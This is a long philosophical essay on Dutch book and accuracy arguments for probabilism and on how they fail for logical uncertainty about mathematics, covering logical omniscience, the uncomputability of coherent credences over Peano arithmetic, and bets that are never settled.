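Some philosophers doubt that losing money has anything to do with whether a belief is reasonable. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara wrote in 1979 that a guaranteed loss "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs". To meet this objection, Joyce argued in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) that incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be, whatever the truth is.

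The mathematics came from a game de Finetti had described. A player assigns a number to each of several statements and later receives a penalty based on the squared distance between each number and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A have a total penalty of $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in both have a total penalty of $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$, so they are more accurate in either case.

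In Joyce's own example, someone has a credence of 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X, which add up to less than 1. Their average penalty is 0.10 if X is true and 0.50 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would reduce these to 0.09 and 0.49.

Plotting each pair of credences as a point on a plane shows why there is always a better pair. The horizontal axis is the credence in A, and the vertical axis is the credence in not-A. The truth is at (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if A is false. The coherent pairs, which add up to 1, are the points on the straight line between these two points. A pair's squared-error penalty is the square of its distance from the truth.

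The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the segment between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner, 0.50. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces the squared distance by 0.02 in both outcomes.

The same reasoning works for any finite number of statements. Each possible outcome gives a list of ones (true) and zeros (false), which is a point in a space with one dimension per statement. A coherent agent's credence in a statement is the total probability of the outcomes in which it is true. The coherent lists of credences are therefore the weighted averages of these points, and they fill the solid shape with those points as its corners.

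Let $p$ be a point outside this shape, $p^*$ the nearest point in it, and $v$ any corner. The angle at $p^*$ between the directions to $p$ and to $v$ is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, one could get closer to $p$ by moving slightly from $p^*$ towards $v$, without leaving the shape. It follows that

$$|p-v|^2\;\ge\;|p-p^*|^2+|p^*-v|^2,$$

so $p^*$ is closer than $p$ to every corner.

The gap between $p$ and $p^*$ also gives a Dutch book. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) raises both values by 0.1, and the opponent wins by selling the agent equal numbers of both tickets. In Joyce's example, going from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.2) lowers both values by 0.1, and the opponent wins by buying equal numbers of both tickets from the agent. The betting and accuracy arguments therefore share the same geometry, although they give different reasons to care about it.

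The accuracy argument depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth, not the squared distance, and that exactly one of three statements is true. Credences of 1/3 in each have a penalty of $2/3+1/3+1/3=4/3$. Credences of 0 in all three are incoherent but have a penalty of 1, so under this measure they do better than the coherent credences whichever statement is true.

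Joyce tried to rule out such measures with conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proved that incoherent credences are dominated under every measure that meets them. Maher, in *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, objected that two of the conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Most people who use accuracy arguments now assume a *strictly proper* measure instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. Under a strictly proper measure, someone with coherent credences expects their own credences to have a lower penalty than any others. Squared error has this property, but plain distance does not, because someone with a credence of 1/3 in a statement expects a lower penalty from a credence of 0.

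This is a sensible requirement for a measure, since without it people would have a reason to abandon credences that fit their evidence. But it protects only coherent credences, and someone who doubts that credences should be coherent may ask why.

### Four premises

The betting argument has four main premises:

- The agent will take either side of a bet, buying or selling at the same price.
- The value of a package of bets is the sum of the values of the bets in it.
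- Somebody settles every bet.
- There is a given list of possible outcomes.

De Finetti secured the first premise through the rules of his betting game, which let the gambler choose the sign of the stake. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) spells out a further rule, that the person who posts the prices must accept every bet. De Finetti required this because people who could turn down bets might post prices that don't reflect what they believe.

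Outside the game, people can refuse to bet, or set a higher price for selling a ticket than for buying it. Suppose an agent buys tickets on A or on not-A at 0.40 and sells either at 0.60. It pays 0.80 for a pair that returns 1, and receives 1.20 for a pair on which it must pay out 1. No opponent can guarantee a profit against these prices, even though the agent has no single price for A.

An agent with incoherent prices of 0.6 and 0.6 might also meet a generous opponent and make a sure gain by selling both tickets for 1.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek used such cases to argue that a possible sure loss proves nothing by itself, because a possible sure gain balances it. He proposed repairing the argument by assuming that agents accept any bet that is fair or better than fair. An agent with coherent prices of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets at 0.6 each, and would make the same gain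 without being open to the loss.

The package premise can fail because money is not equally useful in all amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus home. He might happily risk 2 dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he would have to walk if he lost both. De Finetti dealt with this by keeping the stakes small. One can also state the payoffs in units of value to the agent instead of money, though this assumes that these values are additive.

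Ramsey's remarks suggest a way to make the argument depend less on real bets. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on how the options were presented. In the football example, an agent might value a pair of tickets at 0.5 and a single ticket at 0.4, even though the pair and the single ticket pay the same in every outcome. On this reading, the Dutch book only illustrates the inconsistency, and refusing to bet doesn't remove it. But we still have to assume that the value of the pair is the sum of the two tickets' prices, and that the agent should recognise that the two options pay the same.

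The third premise matters because a ticket that nobody settles doesn't pay. De Finetti therefore required the parties to agree in advance on the circumstances that would show a statement to be true or false. Flaminio and his co-authors add that the parties must be able to reach those circumstances. If they never can, tickets on a statement and on its negation are both worthless, so someone who buys both doesn't get 1 back.

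The fourth premise, the list of outcomes, determines what counts as a sure loss. Suppose tickets on rain and on no rain pay only if the weather station records the answer, which it may fail to do. Prices of 0.40 for each ticket then allow no sure loss, because an opponent who buys both for 0.80 may receive nothing. Hosni and Landes describe a general version, due to the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray, in which a ticket pays only if the available information implies the statement. In that version, prices can avoid a sure loss without being additive. Hosni and Landes also report a theorem by Jeff Paris that, in many kinds of logic, the prices that avoid a sure loss are the weighted averages of the truth values the logic allows.

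Even with an agreed list, it can be hard to tell whether a package of bets loses in every outcome. De Finetti's players have unlimited computing power, which real players lack, and a commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gave an example where this matters. A seller sells one ticket on each of $n$ statements, where each statement combines three simpler ones or their negations, such as "p and not-q and r". Each ticket costs 1 and pays $n+1$ if its statement is true. The seller is sure to lose if and only if, in every outcome, at least one of the $n$ statements is true. No known method can check this quickly in all cases.

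People betting on rain or football usually know what could happen and who will settle the bet. Both premises are harder to defend in mathematics, because a bet on a conjecture may never be settled and someone who hasn't done a calculation can't tell which results are possible.

### Savage's and Cox's derivations

Savage and the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without assuming an opponent who tries to take the agent's money. Savage started with preferences between acts. If a person would rather win a prize when A is true than win the same prize when B is true, they must consider A more likely. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates chooses as if they had coherent credences.

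Savage's framework already guarantees that logically equivalent statements get the same credence, so none of the seven postulates has to require it separately. An event is a set of states of the world, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. "It will rain and blow" and "it will blow and rain" are true in the same states, so they are one event, and an agent can't prefer a prize on one to the same prize on the other. This holds for all logically equivalent statements, even when it takes a long proof to show that they are equivalent.

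Cox started with degrees of plausibility. He wanted them to be real numbers, and he wanted the plausibility of not-A to depend only on that of A. He also assumed that, given some information $C$, the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B given $C$ and that of A given both B and $C$. Call this dependence $F$, so that

$$(A\wedge B\mid C)=F\big[(B\mid C),\,(A\mid B\wedge C)\big].$$

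Now add a third statement, D. "(A and B) and D" is logically equivalent to "A and (B and D)", and Cox gave equivalent statements the same plausibility. If one works out both with $F$, they agree only if

$$F(x,F(y,z))=F(F(x,y),z).$$

Multiplication satisfies this equation. If $F$ also meets some further conditions, such as always increasing with each of its inputs, rescaling the plausibilities turns every solution into multiplication. This gives the usual rule for the probability that two things are both true. Cox obtained the rule for negation in a similar way, by treating "not not-A" as equivalent to A.

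The Dutch book proof requires the same assumption when it treats two tickets, one on A and one on B, as interchangeable with a single ticket on "A or B", where A and B are mutually exclusive. All three derivations therefore assume a person who already recognises logical equivalences.

### Norton's objection

In *Why Not Bayes*, the philosopher John Norton argues that no proof could show that everyone's beliefs must follow the rules of probability. In a valid proof, the premises are at least as strong as the conclusion. Anyone who doubts the conclusion should therefore expect to find a premise they have as much reason to doubt. He thinks it would be better to assume probabilities from the start.

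Norton looks for such a premise in each derivation. Savage requires preferences to be transitive, but Norton sees nothing to stop him from preferring apple pie to cherry pie, cherry pie to apricot pie, and apricot pie to apple pie. The usual reply is that someone could charge him a dollar for each swap and lead him back to the pie he started with. Norton answers that this shows only that he should be careful about swapping pies. He also objects to Cox's claim that plausibilities are real numbers, on the grounds that some plausibilities may not be comparable.

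Norton objects mainly that the Dutch book argument makes people express their beliefs as bets for money, and so as numbers on a single scale. He also objects to the assumption that a bet has a fair price at which an agent will take either side. He imagines an agent who makes the same bet many times, for example on whether each person in a telephone directory was born on a Monday. Each ticket costs $q$ and pays $1$ if its statement is true. If a proportion $r$ of the statements are true, a buyer gains $r-q$ per ticket on average and a seller gains $q-r$. The two sides do equally well only if $q=r$. Proportions always obey the rules of probability, so Norton concludes that assuming fair prices already assumes those rules.

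But the argument requires only that the agent consider a price fair, not that both sides of the bet actually do equally well. The agent with prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain will take either side of each bet and so satisfies the premise, although no proportions could match those prices. The contradiction appears only when one combines the two bets and notes that exactly one ticket will pay, so the fair-price premise doesn't contain the conclusion by itself.

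His general point applies to every valid proof, including proofs in geometry. A proof is still useful if people have reasons to accept its premises that don't depend on its conclusion. Most people would agree, without any theory of probability, that paying 1.20 for a certain return of 1 is a mistake.

This reply works well for prices but less well for credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brian Hedden's objection to the step from prices to credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and uses both to work out what a ticket on A is worth. At a price of $x$, they expect to gain $0.6(1-x)-0.6x$, which is zero when $x$ is 0.5. They would reach the same price for not-A, and nobody could make a Dutch book against them. The usual argument says that their price for A should be 0.6, but this assumes that their credence in not-A is 0.4. The step from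 prices to credences therefore requires either a separate reason to equate the two or an argument about accuracy, which has its own disputed premise about how to measure error.

Norton accepts that the rules of probability are right for people in casinos, insurance and futures markets, who have to put a price on uncertainty and face others who will take either side. He denies only that this tells everyone else what to believe. Leaving an umbrella at home is a bet against rain, but everyday decisions like this rarely require anyone to name a price at which they would take either side. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent whose job is to post prices.

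### What the argument leaves open

Even for such an agent, the argument rules out some combinations of prices but gives no reason to prefer any one of the rest. The accuracy argument likewise gives no reason to prefer either of Manfred's two values for heads, 0.5 and 0.99999. Under squared error, credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails have a penalty of 0.50 however the coin lands. Credences of 0.99999 in heads and 0.00001 in tails have a penalty of almost 0 if the coin lands heads and almost 2 if it lands tails, so neither pair dominates the other.

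Not every coherent pair is better than a given incoherent one. Credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails have a penalty of 0.52 however the coin lands, and the only coherent pairs that improve on this in both outcomes have a credence in heads between about 0.49 and 0.51. If the coin lands tails, the incoherent agent does far better than a coherent agent whose credence in heads was 0.99999. Preferring 0.5 to 0.99999 requires evidence about the coin or a reason to start from one probability instead of another. For mathematical statements, that reason would have to come from the choice of a logical prior.

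## Where the dominance argument fails for mathematics

The dominance argument depends on a list of possible outcomes, and the usual list contains every logically possible outcome. The list for rain tomorrow has two entries, but the list for a digit of pi has only one, because the definition of pi determines the digit.

### Only one possible outcome

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten candidates for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. Whichever digit is correct, the squared-error penalty is $0.9^2+9\times0.1^2=0.90$. Credence 1 in the true digit and 0 in the others has a penalty of 0. The list of possible outcomes has only one entry, so credences that do worse in that outcome do worse in every outcome. Certainty of the true digit therefore dominates the agent's credences. The betting argument leads to the same conclusion, as it did for the bookie who priced the sixth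 digit of pi at 4.5.

The same reasoning applies to every statement that PA proves or refutes, so the argument requires *logical omniscience*, which is certainty of every logical consequence of what one accepts. This requirement is stronger than intended. In the rain example, the agent can see that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 beat 0.6 and 0.6 without knowing whether it will rain, but no agent can see which credences are best for the digit without computing it. When only one outcome counts, an agent can avoid dominated credences only by being certain of the right answer.

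The standard does rank uncertain credences, but the agent can't always use the ranking. For the last digit of the trillionth prime, credences of 1/4 in each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 have a penalty of 0.75, credences of 0.1 in each of the ten digits have a penalty of 0.90, and certainty of 7 has a penalty of 2. An agent who has narrowed the digit down to 1, 3, 7 or 9 can calculate the first two penalties, because they are the same whichever of the four is correct. But the third penalty would be 0 if the digit were 7, so the agent can't tell where certainty of 7 belongs in the ranking.

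Open conjectures may seem to escape, because a coherent agent can be unsure of a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. But its uncertainty is of an odd kind. Shalizi (2021), in *Bayesianism in Math*, points out that new theorems cannot change it. A theorem $T$ already has probability 1, so for any conjecture $C$,

$$P(C\mid T)=\frac{P(C\wedge T)}{P(T)}=P(C).$$

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and mathematicians saw this as a great step towards the twin prime conjecture. A coherent agent would have learned nothing from the proof. Shalizi concludes that such an agent is a "very, very bad formalization of a human mathematician".

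If a sixth Fermat prime exists, PA proves that it does, and a coherent agent's credence is 1. So the agent can be unsure only if no sixth Fermat prime exists and PA fails to prove this. Its uncertainty then comes entirely from models of PA with extra elements, in which some exponent larger than every ordinary number gives a "prime". A mathematician who wonders whether a sixth Fermat prime exists is not wondering about those models.

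Gaifman's condition, a natural-looking rule, excludes them. It requires the credence that some number has a property to be the limit, as $n$ grows, of the credence that at least one of the numbers up to $n$ has it. For Fermat primes, a calculation settles each of these finite claims, so a coherent agent gives each one 0 or 1, and the limit is also 0 or 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) extends this step by step to the whole language of arithmetic. Any coherent assignment that meets the condition gives probability 1 to every truth about the ordinary natural numbers and 0 to every falsehood. The twin prime conjecture then has only one possible outcome, as the digit of pi does.

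Some writers have tried to avoid omniscience by leaving hard statements without a probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues list this among the existing replies to Savage's challenge. Shalizi considers an agent that has probabilities only for what it can easily deduce. For a conjecture, the statements that imply it set a lower limit on its probability, and the statements it implies set an upper limit. But everything the agent can easily deduce has a probability of 0 or 1, so the limits for an unsettled conjecture are 0 and 1.

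### Better information and Dutch books

It is misleading to say, as people who discuss bets on mathematics often do, that an opponent who knows the digits of pi can make a Dutch book against someone who doesn't. With a face-down playing card, an agent might price a ticket on each suit at 0.25, and an opponent who has peeked might buy the ticket on hearts and collect 1. The agent's prices would still be reasonable. If the card had been a spade, the opponent would have bought the ticket on spades. Someone who has computed the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is like the opponent who peeked. Prices of 0.1 on each of the ten possible digits add up to 1, so an opponent who doesn't know the digit can't make a certain profit from them.

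An agent can understand two mathematical statements without knowing how they are related. Let $N$ be the number of primes below $10^{100}$, which nobody has counted. Let A be "$N$ is odd" and B be "$N^3-N$ is divisible by 24". An agent who sees no connection might price A and B at 0.5 each and "A and B" at 0.25. But A implies B. The number $N^3-N$ is the product of the consecutive integers $N-1$, $N$ and $N+1$, so it is divisible by 3. If $N$ is odd, then $N-1$ and $N+1$ are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product is divisible by 8.

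An opponent who knows this buys a ticket on not-A for 0.50 and a ticket on "A and B" for 0.25.

| A: $N$ is odd | B: $N^3-N$ is divisible by 24 | The two tickets pay, together | The agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | −0.25 |
| False | True | 1 | −0.25 |
| False | False | 1 | −0.25 |
| True | False | 0 | +0.75 |

The agent considers the four combinations equally likely, so its average gain is zero and the bets look fair. But the combination in the last row is impossible, and the agent loses 0.25 in each of the others. This is a real Dutch book, because the opponent wins without knowing whether $N$ is odd.

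The agent can stop the opponent who knows that A implies B just by giving "A and B" the same price as A, and it can go on pricing A at 0.5. It can stop the opponent who has computed the digit of pi only by knowing the digit.

It is less clear that the Dutch book shows a fault in the agent. Suppose A is instead "the nine o'clock train is late" and B is "the ferry leaves late", and the opponent has found out that the ferry always waits for the train. The same purchases at the same prices earn the opponent the same 0.25. Most people would say that this agent was merely uninformed, because the train could be late and the ferry punctual without contradiction. An odd $N$ for which $N^3-N$ is not divisible by 24 is logically impossible. Yet an agent who has not found the proof is as uninformed about the arithmetic as about the ferry, and the two losses look the same to it. The Dutch book is a good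 criticism of an agent who knows the implication or could easily have worked it out. It is a good criticism of other agents only if we already assume that people ought to know all the logical relations between their statements.

### No program is coherent over arithmetic

The robot with ten seconds to name a digit can be incoherent simply because it lacks time, but no program can assign coherent credences to all the sentences of PA, however long it spends on each one.

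Credences can have infinitely many decimal places, so we say a program *computes* an assignment if, given any sentence and any margin of error, it eventually prints a fraction within that margin of the sentence's credence. Suppose a program could do this for an assignment that gives 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. We could then build a program, D, that uses it to approximate a sentence's credence to within 0.1 and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. D would answer every sentence, with "yes" for all the theorems and "no" for all the refutable sentences.

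Gödel's method of self-reference produces a sentence $G$ that PA proves to be equivalent to "D answers no to $G$". D has to answer yes or no.

- If D answers yes, PA can prove that it does, by writing out the steps of the program. PA therefore refutes "D answers no to $G$", and so refutes $G$. But D answers no to every sentence that PA refutes.
- If D answers no, PA can prove that too, and so proves $G$. But D answers yes to every theorem.

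Either way there is a contradiction, so D does not exist, and neither does the program that computed the credences.

Logicians call the theorems of PA and its refutable sentences *recursively inseparable*, meaning that no program can sort all sentences into two piles with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, even if it may put the remaining sentences in either pile. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura 2026) credits this result to a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan and applies it to question-answering systems that may abstain. Letting a system abstain on the sentences that PA leaves open doesn't help, because it must still recognise all the others. A program that is allowed never to answer can avoid mistakes by searching for a proof or a refutation and staying silent until it finds one. But it runs forever on the sentences that PA leaves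 open, and someone who posts betting prices has to name a number.

Mercier and colleagues give another proof that no coherent assignment is computable. Given a computable coherent assignment, a program could go through all the sentences in order, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the joint probability of its choices stays above zero. Its choices would form a complete consistent extension of PA, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no program can generate one.

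The proof with $G$ doesn't use additivity, so it requires less than full coherence. It would still work if the program gave theorems at least 0.6 and refutable sentences at most 0.4, because D could separate them using a smaller margin of error. So no program can stay within 0.4 of a coherent assignment on every sentence.

It matters that the theory is arithmetic. In pure logic, a computable function can give 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction, although discussions of logical uncertainty sometimes claim that none can. One such function gives a sentence 1 if it is true in a world that contains exactly one object, and 0 if it is false, where the basic predicates true of that object are fixed in advance. In this world, "everything is red" and "something is red" both mean that the one object is red, so a program can drop the quantifiers from any sentence and calculate whether the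 rest is true. Every tautology gets 1, every contradiction gets 0, and two sentences that exclude each other are never both true, so the assignment is coherent over pure logic.

The assignment is silly because it gives probability 1 to the claim that only one thing exists. It also fails for PA, which proves that 0 and 1 are different. Some weaker mathematical theories do have computable coherent assignments. Imamura mentions Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. It proves every sentence or its negation, and a program can in principle decide which, so the program can give theorems 1 and everything else 0.

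For PA, a program can at best approach a coherent assignment, and it can never determine how close it is. Mercier and colleagues build such an assignment by going through the sentences in order and adding each to PA unless the earlier choices refute it, in which case they add its negation. A program can't determine for certain whether the earlier choices refute a sentence, but it can guess that they don't and reverse that guess if it finds a refutation. Each sentence's value changes only finitely many times and then stays at 0 or 1. A weighted mixture of several such assignments also allows values in between.

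But nobody can tell when the last change has happened, or whether the present value is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with large-sample statistics, where researchers trust a method that is right in the limit because they know roughly how fast its errors shrink. Without such a rate, they argue, being right in the limit is no reason to trust the present value.

Despite this result, an agent with incoherent prices for A, B and "A and B" can't defend them by saying that coherence is uncomputable. The Dutch book theorem is about finite lists of sentences, and for any finite list some program has coherent prices, if only because someone could have stored the right numbers in it. The result applies only to general methods, which will price any sentence they are given. For every such method, some coherent assignment dominates its prices, so the fact that a method is dominated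 is no reason to choose another one.

### Bets that nobody settles

A bet on the twin prime conjecture may never pay out, even for an agent with unlimited computing power, because the accepted axioms may neither prove nor refute the conjecture.

Suppose a ticket on a statement pays 1 when someone proves it, and let A and B be mutually exclusive statements. An agent prices the tickets on A and B at $a$ and $b$, and the ticket on "A or B" at $c$. The classical argument compares the pair of tickets with the single ticket, but this comparison now has four cases instead of three.

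| What people eventually prove | The tickets on A and on B pay, together | The ticket on "A or B" pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| "A or B", but neither A nor B | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

The half of the argument that covers $a+b > c$ still works. As before, an opponent sells the agent the pair and buys the single ticket. Whenever the pair pays 1, the single ticket also pays 1, so the agent loses at least $a+b-c$.

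If $c$ is greater than $a+b$, the bookie in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account "simply reverses the direction of the bets". Here that is risky. In the third row, the opponent has to pay 1 on the single ticket and collects nothing on the pair. So the agent is safe from a sure loss as long as

$$P(A)+P(B)\le P(A\vee B).$$

Writers on logical uncertainty sometimes call this rule sub-additivity, although the usual name in mathematics is superadditivity.

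The third row is a realistic case. Mathematicians can prove that at least one of $e+\pi$ and $e\times\pi$ is irrational, but nobody has proved that either particular number is. A ticket on the proved claim would have paid long ago, while separate tickets on the irrationality of each number would still be unpaid. The simplest case is a conjecture and its negation. Classical logic proves "A or not-A" in one line for any A, so a ticket on it pays at once. Tickets on A and on not-A may never pay, and an agent can safely price them at, say, 0.3 and 0.2.

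Jaffray's tickets work in the same way. *Coherence in the aggregate* (2016) reports his proof that prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they fit a *belief function*, a tool from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. A belief function spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible final states of knowledge, and the price of a statement is the total weight of the states that imply it. In the example, the agent could put 0.3 on a proof of A, 0.2 on a refutation and 0.5 on neither. All three states imply "A or not-A", so its price is 1.

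Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, prefers to keep additivity and change the logic. In *intuitionistic* logic, one may assert "A or B" only when one is in a position to assert A or to assert B, so "A or not-A" is not automatically true. Weatherson's tickets follow this reading. A ticket on A wins when A becomes known, and a ticket on "A or B" wins only if the ticket on A or the ticket on B does. This removes the third row of the table. His credences satisfy four conditions:

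- A contradiction has credence 0.
- A theorem of intuitionistic logic has credence 1.
- If A implies B, the credence of A is no higher than that of B.
- $P(A)+P(B)=P(A\vee B)+P(A\wedge B)$.

A Dutch book argument supports the last condition. One pair consists of tickets on A and on B, and a second pair consists of tickets on "A or B" and on "A and B". If neither A nor B becomes known, no ticket in either pair wins. If just one becomes known, one ticket in each pair wins, and if both do, all four win. The pairs always pay the same, so they should have the same price.

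Requiring additivity only for statements that exclude each other, as the classical axioms do, would not be enough. If A and B could both become known, an agent could then value a ticket on "A or B" at 1 and tickets on A and on B at 0. An opponent would sell the agent the first ticket for 1 and buy the other two from the agent for nothing. Whenever the agent's ticket won, at least one of the opponent's would win too, so the agent would lose at least 1.

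Weatherson also proves the converse. For any $k$ tickets, the four conditions imply that the prices add up to the price of "at least one wins", plus the price of "at least two win", and so on up to $k$. If one collection of tickets always pays at least as much as another, each term in its sum is at least as large as the corresponding term for the other, so the agent never values it less. The proof assumes that an agent values a collection at the sum of its tickets' prices, which Weatherson admits is unrealistic.

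The right price evidently depends on the terms of the ticket. In *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, Dietz (2010) likewise finds that, for another non-classical logic in which some statements have no truth value, a Dutch book argument supports different notions of probability depending on what happens to a bet on such a statement. For a conjecture A with weights of 0.3 on a proof, 0.2 on a refutation and 0.5 on neither, three sets of terms give three sets of prices.

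| Terms of the ticket | A | not-A | "A or not-A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when someone proves the statement in classical logic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pays on the same condition, but an "or" ticket needs a winning ticket on one side | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Returns the buyer's money if nobody ever settles the statement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

With refunds, a buyer of A at price $x$ expects to gain $0.3(1-x)-0.2x$, which is zero when $x = 0.6$. The prices of A and not-A then add up to 1 again, since the same events settle both tickets. Two different conjectures may be settled in different circumstances, so refunds don't restore additivity in general.

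All three rows describe an agent with the same expectations about what mathematicians will prove. This makes it hard to read the prices as credences. An agent who prices A at 0.3 might have a credence of 0.6 in A but think there is only an even chance that anyone will ever settle it. Weatherson's view is natural for someone who thinks that a statement is true only if people could come to know it, and he addresses much of his argument to philosophers with such views. Someone who thinks that the twin prime conjecture is true or false regardless of what anyone proves can accept every price in the table and still have additive credences.

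Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, argue that a little doubt about classical logic is enough. An agent with a credence of 0.95 in classical logic and 0.05 in intuitionistic logic should mix the two kinds of probability in those proportions. With the numbers in the table, its credence in "A or not-A" is $0.95\times1+0.05\times0.5=0.975$. They prove that such a mixture satisfies the intuitionistic rules but, in general, not the classical ones. But an agent who accepts PA along with its classical logic has no doubt about which logic is correct, and its tickets may still go unpaid.

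### Coherence as an ideal

Nothing here shows that coherent credences are a mistake. They satisfy $P(A)+P(B)\le P(A\vee B)$ with equality and meet Weatherson's four conditions. Coherent *prices* are slightly harder to defend when tickets may go unpaid. An agent who buys tickets on A and on not-A for a total of 1 gets back 1 if someone settles the question and nothing otherwise. It isn't sure to lose, but it can't gain, so it should accept those prices only if it is certain that someone will settle the question.

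Someone could reply that coherence is still the right ideal, and that limited reasoners should come as close to it as they can. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues say it is reasonable to ask that a good reasoner's beliefs about logic become coherent in the limit.

There is a good argument that an agent's prices should become coherent in the limit, at least when the bets are eventually settled. Suppose its prices for some finite set of statements converge to incoherent values. Then some set of bets at those prices loses the agent a fixed amount in every logically possible outcome, and a finite proof shows this. An opponent who finds the proof can offer the bets repeatedly, and the agent will accept them forever. With unlimited time, the agent would eventually find the proof itself, so limited computing time does not excuse the incoherence. Coherence in the limit is also attainable,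 since *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) proves that its computable prices converge to a coherent assignment. The argument is weaker for conjectures that nobody ever settles, because an opponent who buys bets on A and on not-A for a total of 0.7 may never collect the payout of 1.

The trouble starts when a reasoner has to stop early and wants to be as close to coherent as possible, because much depends on how one measures closeness. One measure is the largest gap, over all sentences, between the reasoner's credence and a coherent one. A program that gives every sentence 0.5 has a gap of at most 0.5. No program can guarantee a smaller gap, by the same argument that ruled out staying within 0.4, so a program that uses no information about the sentences is optimal on this measure.

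Counting the sentences on which the reasoner agrees exactly with a coherent agent is no better, because a rash guess can count as closer to coherent than a sensible one. For the last digit of the trillionth prime, a reasoner who is certain of 7 matches a coherent agent on at least eight of the ten digits, while one who gives 1/4 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 matches it on only six.

Squared distance puts these two in the right order, but for a settled question the only coherent credences are the true ones, so the distance from coherence is the inaccuracy. Seidenfeld and colleagues propose another measure as a guide to uncertainty about mathematics, the *rate of incoherence*, which is roughly the sure loss an opponent can force relative to the size of the bets. For a ticket on the true digit at a price of $p$, the sure loss is $1-p$. In general, an agent can't calculate either measure without knowing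 the true digit.

Ideals in other fields guide people better than this one because people can usually tell whether a change brings them closer. A chess player who can't find the perfect move can still see that a particular move loses the queen. The agent betting on $N$, the number of primes below 10<sup>100</sup>, can also recognize an improvement once it has found the proof that A implies B. Its credences of 0.5 in not-A and 0.25 in "A and B" should add up to 1, and the nearest pair that does is 0.625 and 0.375. The change lowers its penalty whether $N$ is even (from about 0.31 to 0.28) or odd (from about 0.81 to 0.78), so the agent can tell that the new credences are better without counting the primes.

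## Coherence relative to what the reasoner has worked out

The agent betting on $N$, the number of primes below 10<sup>100</sup>, could improve its prices once it had the proof that A implies B, because the proof ruled out one of the four combinations of truth values it had been considering. Until then, it had no reason to exclude any of them. This suggests repairing the dominance argument by applying it to the combinations the reasoner has not yet ruled out, instead of the logically possible ones.

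### Hacking's personal possibilities

Hacking made this proposal in 1967, in his reply to Savage. An outcome is *personally possible* for someone at a given time if nothing they have done, such as observing, calculating or following a proof, has ruled it out. Pettigrew builds a fuller theory on this idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). In his theory, an outcome is any assignment of true or false to each statement. It can be logically impossible, as long as the person hasn't found that out.

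The mathematics of the dominance argument carries over unchanged, because the proof doesn't require outcomes to be logically possible. Each outcome is a list of ones and zeros, and credences avoid dominance exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists.

Someone who knows only that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is one of ten digits has ten personally possible outcomes. Credences of 0.1 in each are an average of the ten outcomes, so nothing dominates them, but credences of 0.12 in each are dominated because they add up to 1.2. The robot that has excluded the even digits and 5 as the last digit of the trillionth prime must give those digits 0, but it can divide its credence among 1, 3, 7 and 9 in any way.

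Pettigrew defends this choice of outcomes by considering a shorter list. If only the actual outcome counted, anyone who gave a face-down card a 0.25 probability of being a heart would be irrational, whatever the card was. That is absurd, because they had no way to tell which probability was best. Someone who hasn't found a proof is in the same position. But if an alternative set of probabilities is better in every outcome they have left open, they can recognize the fault in their own without finding the proof.

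In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams (2018) reaches nearly the same rule from doubts about logic. His example is the liar sentence L, which is the sentence "L is not true". One philosopher fully accepts "L or not-L", another fully rejects it, and a listener who can't decide between them gives it a credence of 0.5. Both philosophers must call the listener irrational if rationality requires following the correct logic. Williams thinks the listener is reasonable and finds a gap in the accuracy argument. The argument shows that some other credences are more accurate in every logically possible outcome, but this gives the listener a reason to change only if they regard no other outcomes as possible.

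### Garber's entailments and Gaifman's limited stock

Hacking's reasoner needs no logic in advance. Two later proposals keep some of it.

In 1983, Daniel Garber tried to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Decades before Einstein published his equations for gravity (H), astronomers knew that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts (E). A physicist who is already certain of E can't become more confident in H by learning E. Garber answered that the physicist learns that H entails E, and he treated "H entails E" as a separate statement with its own credence.

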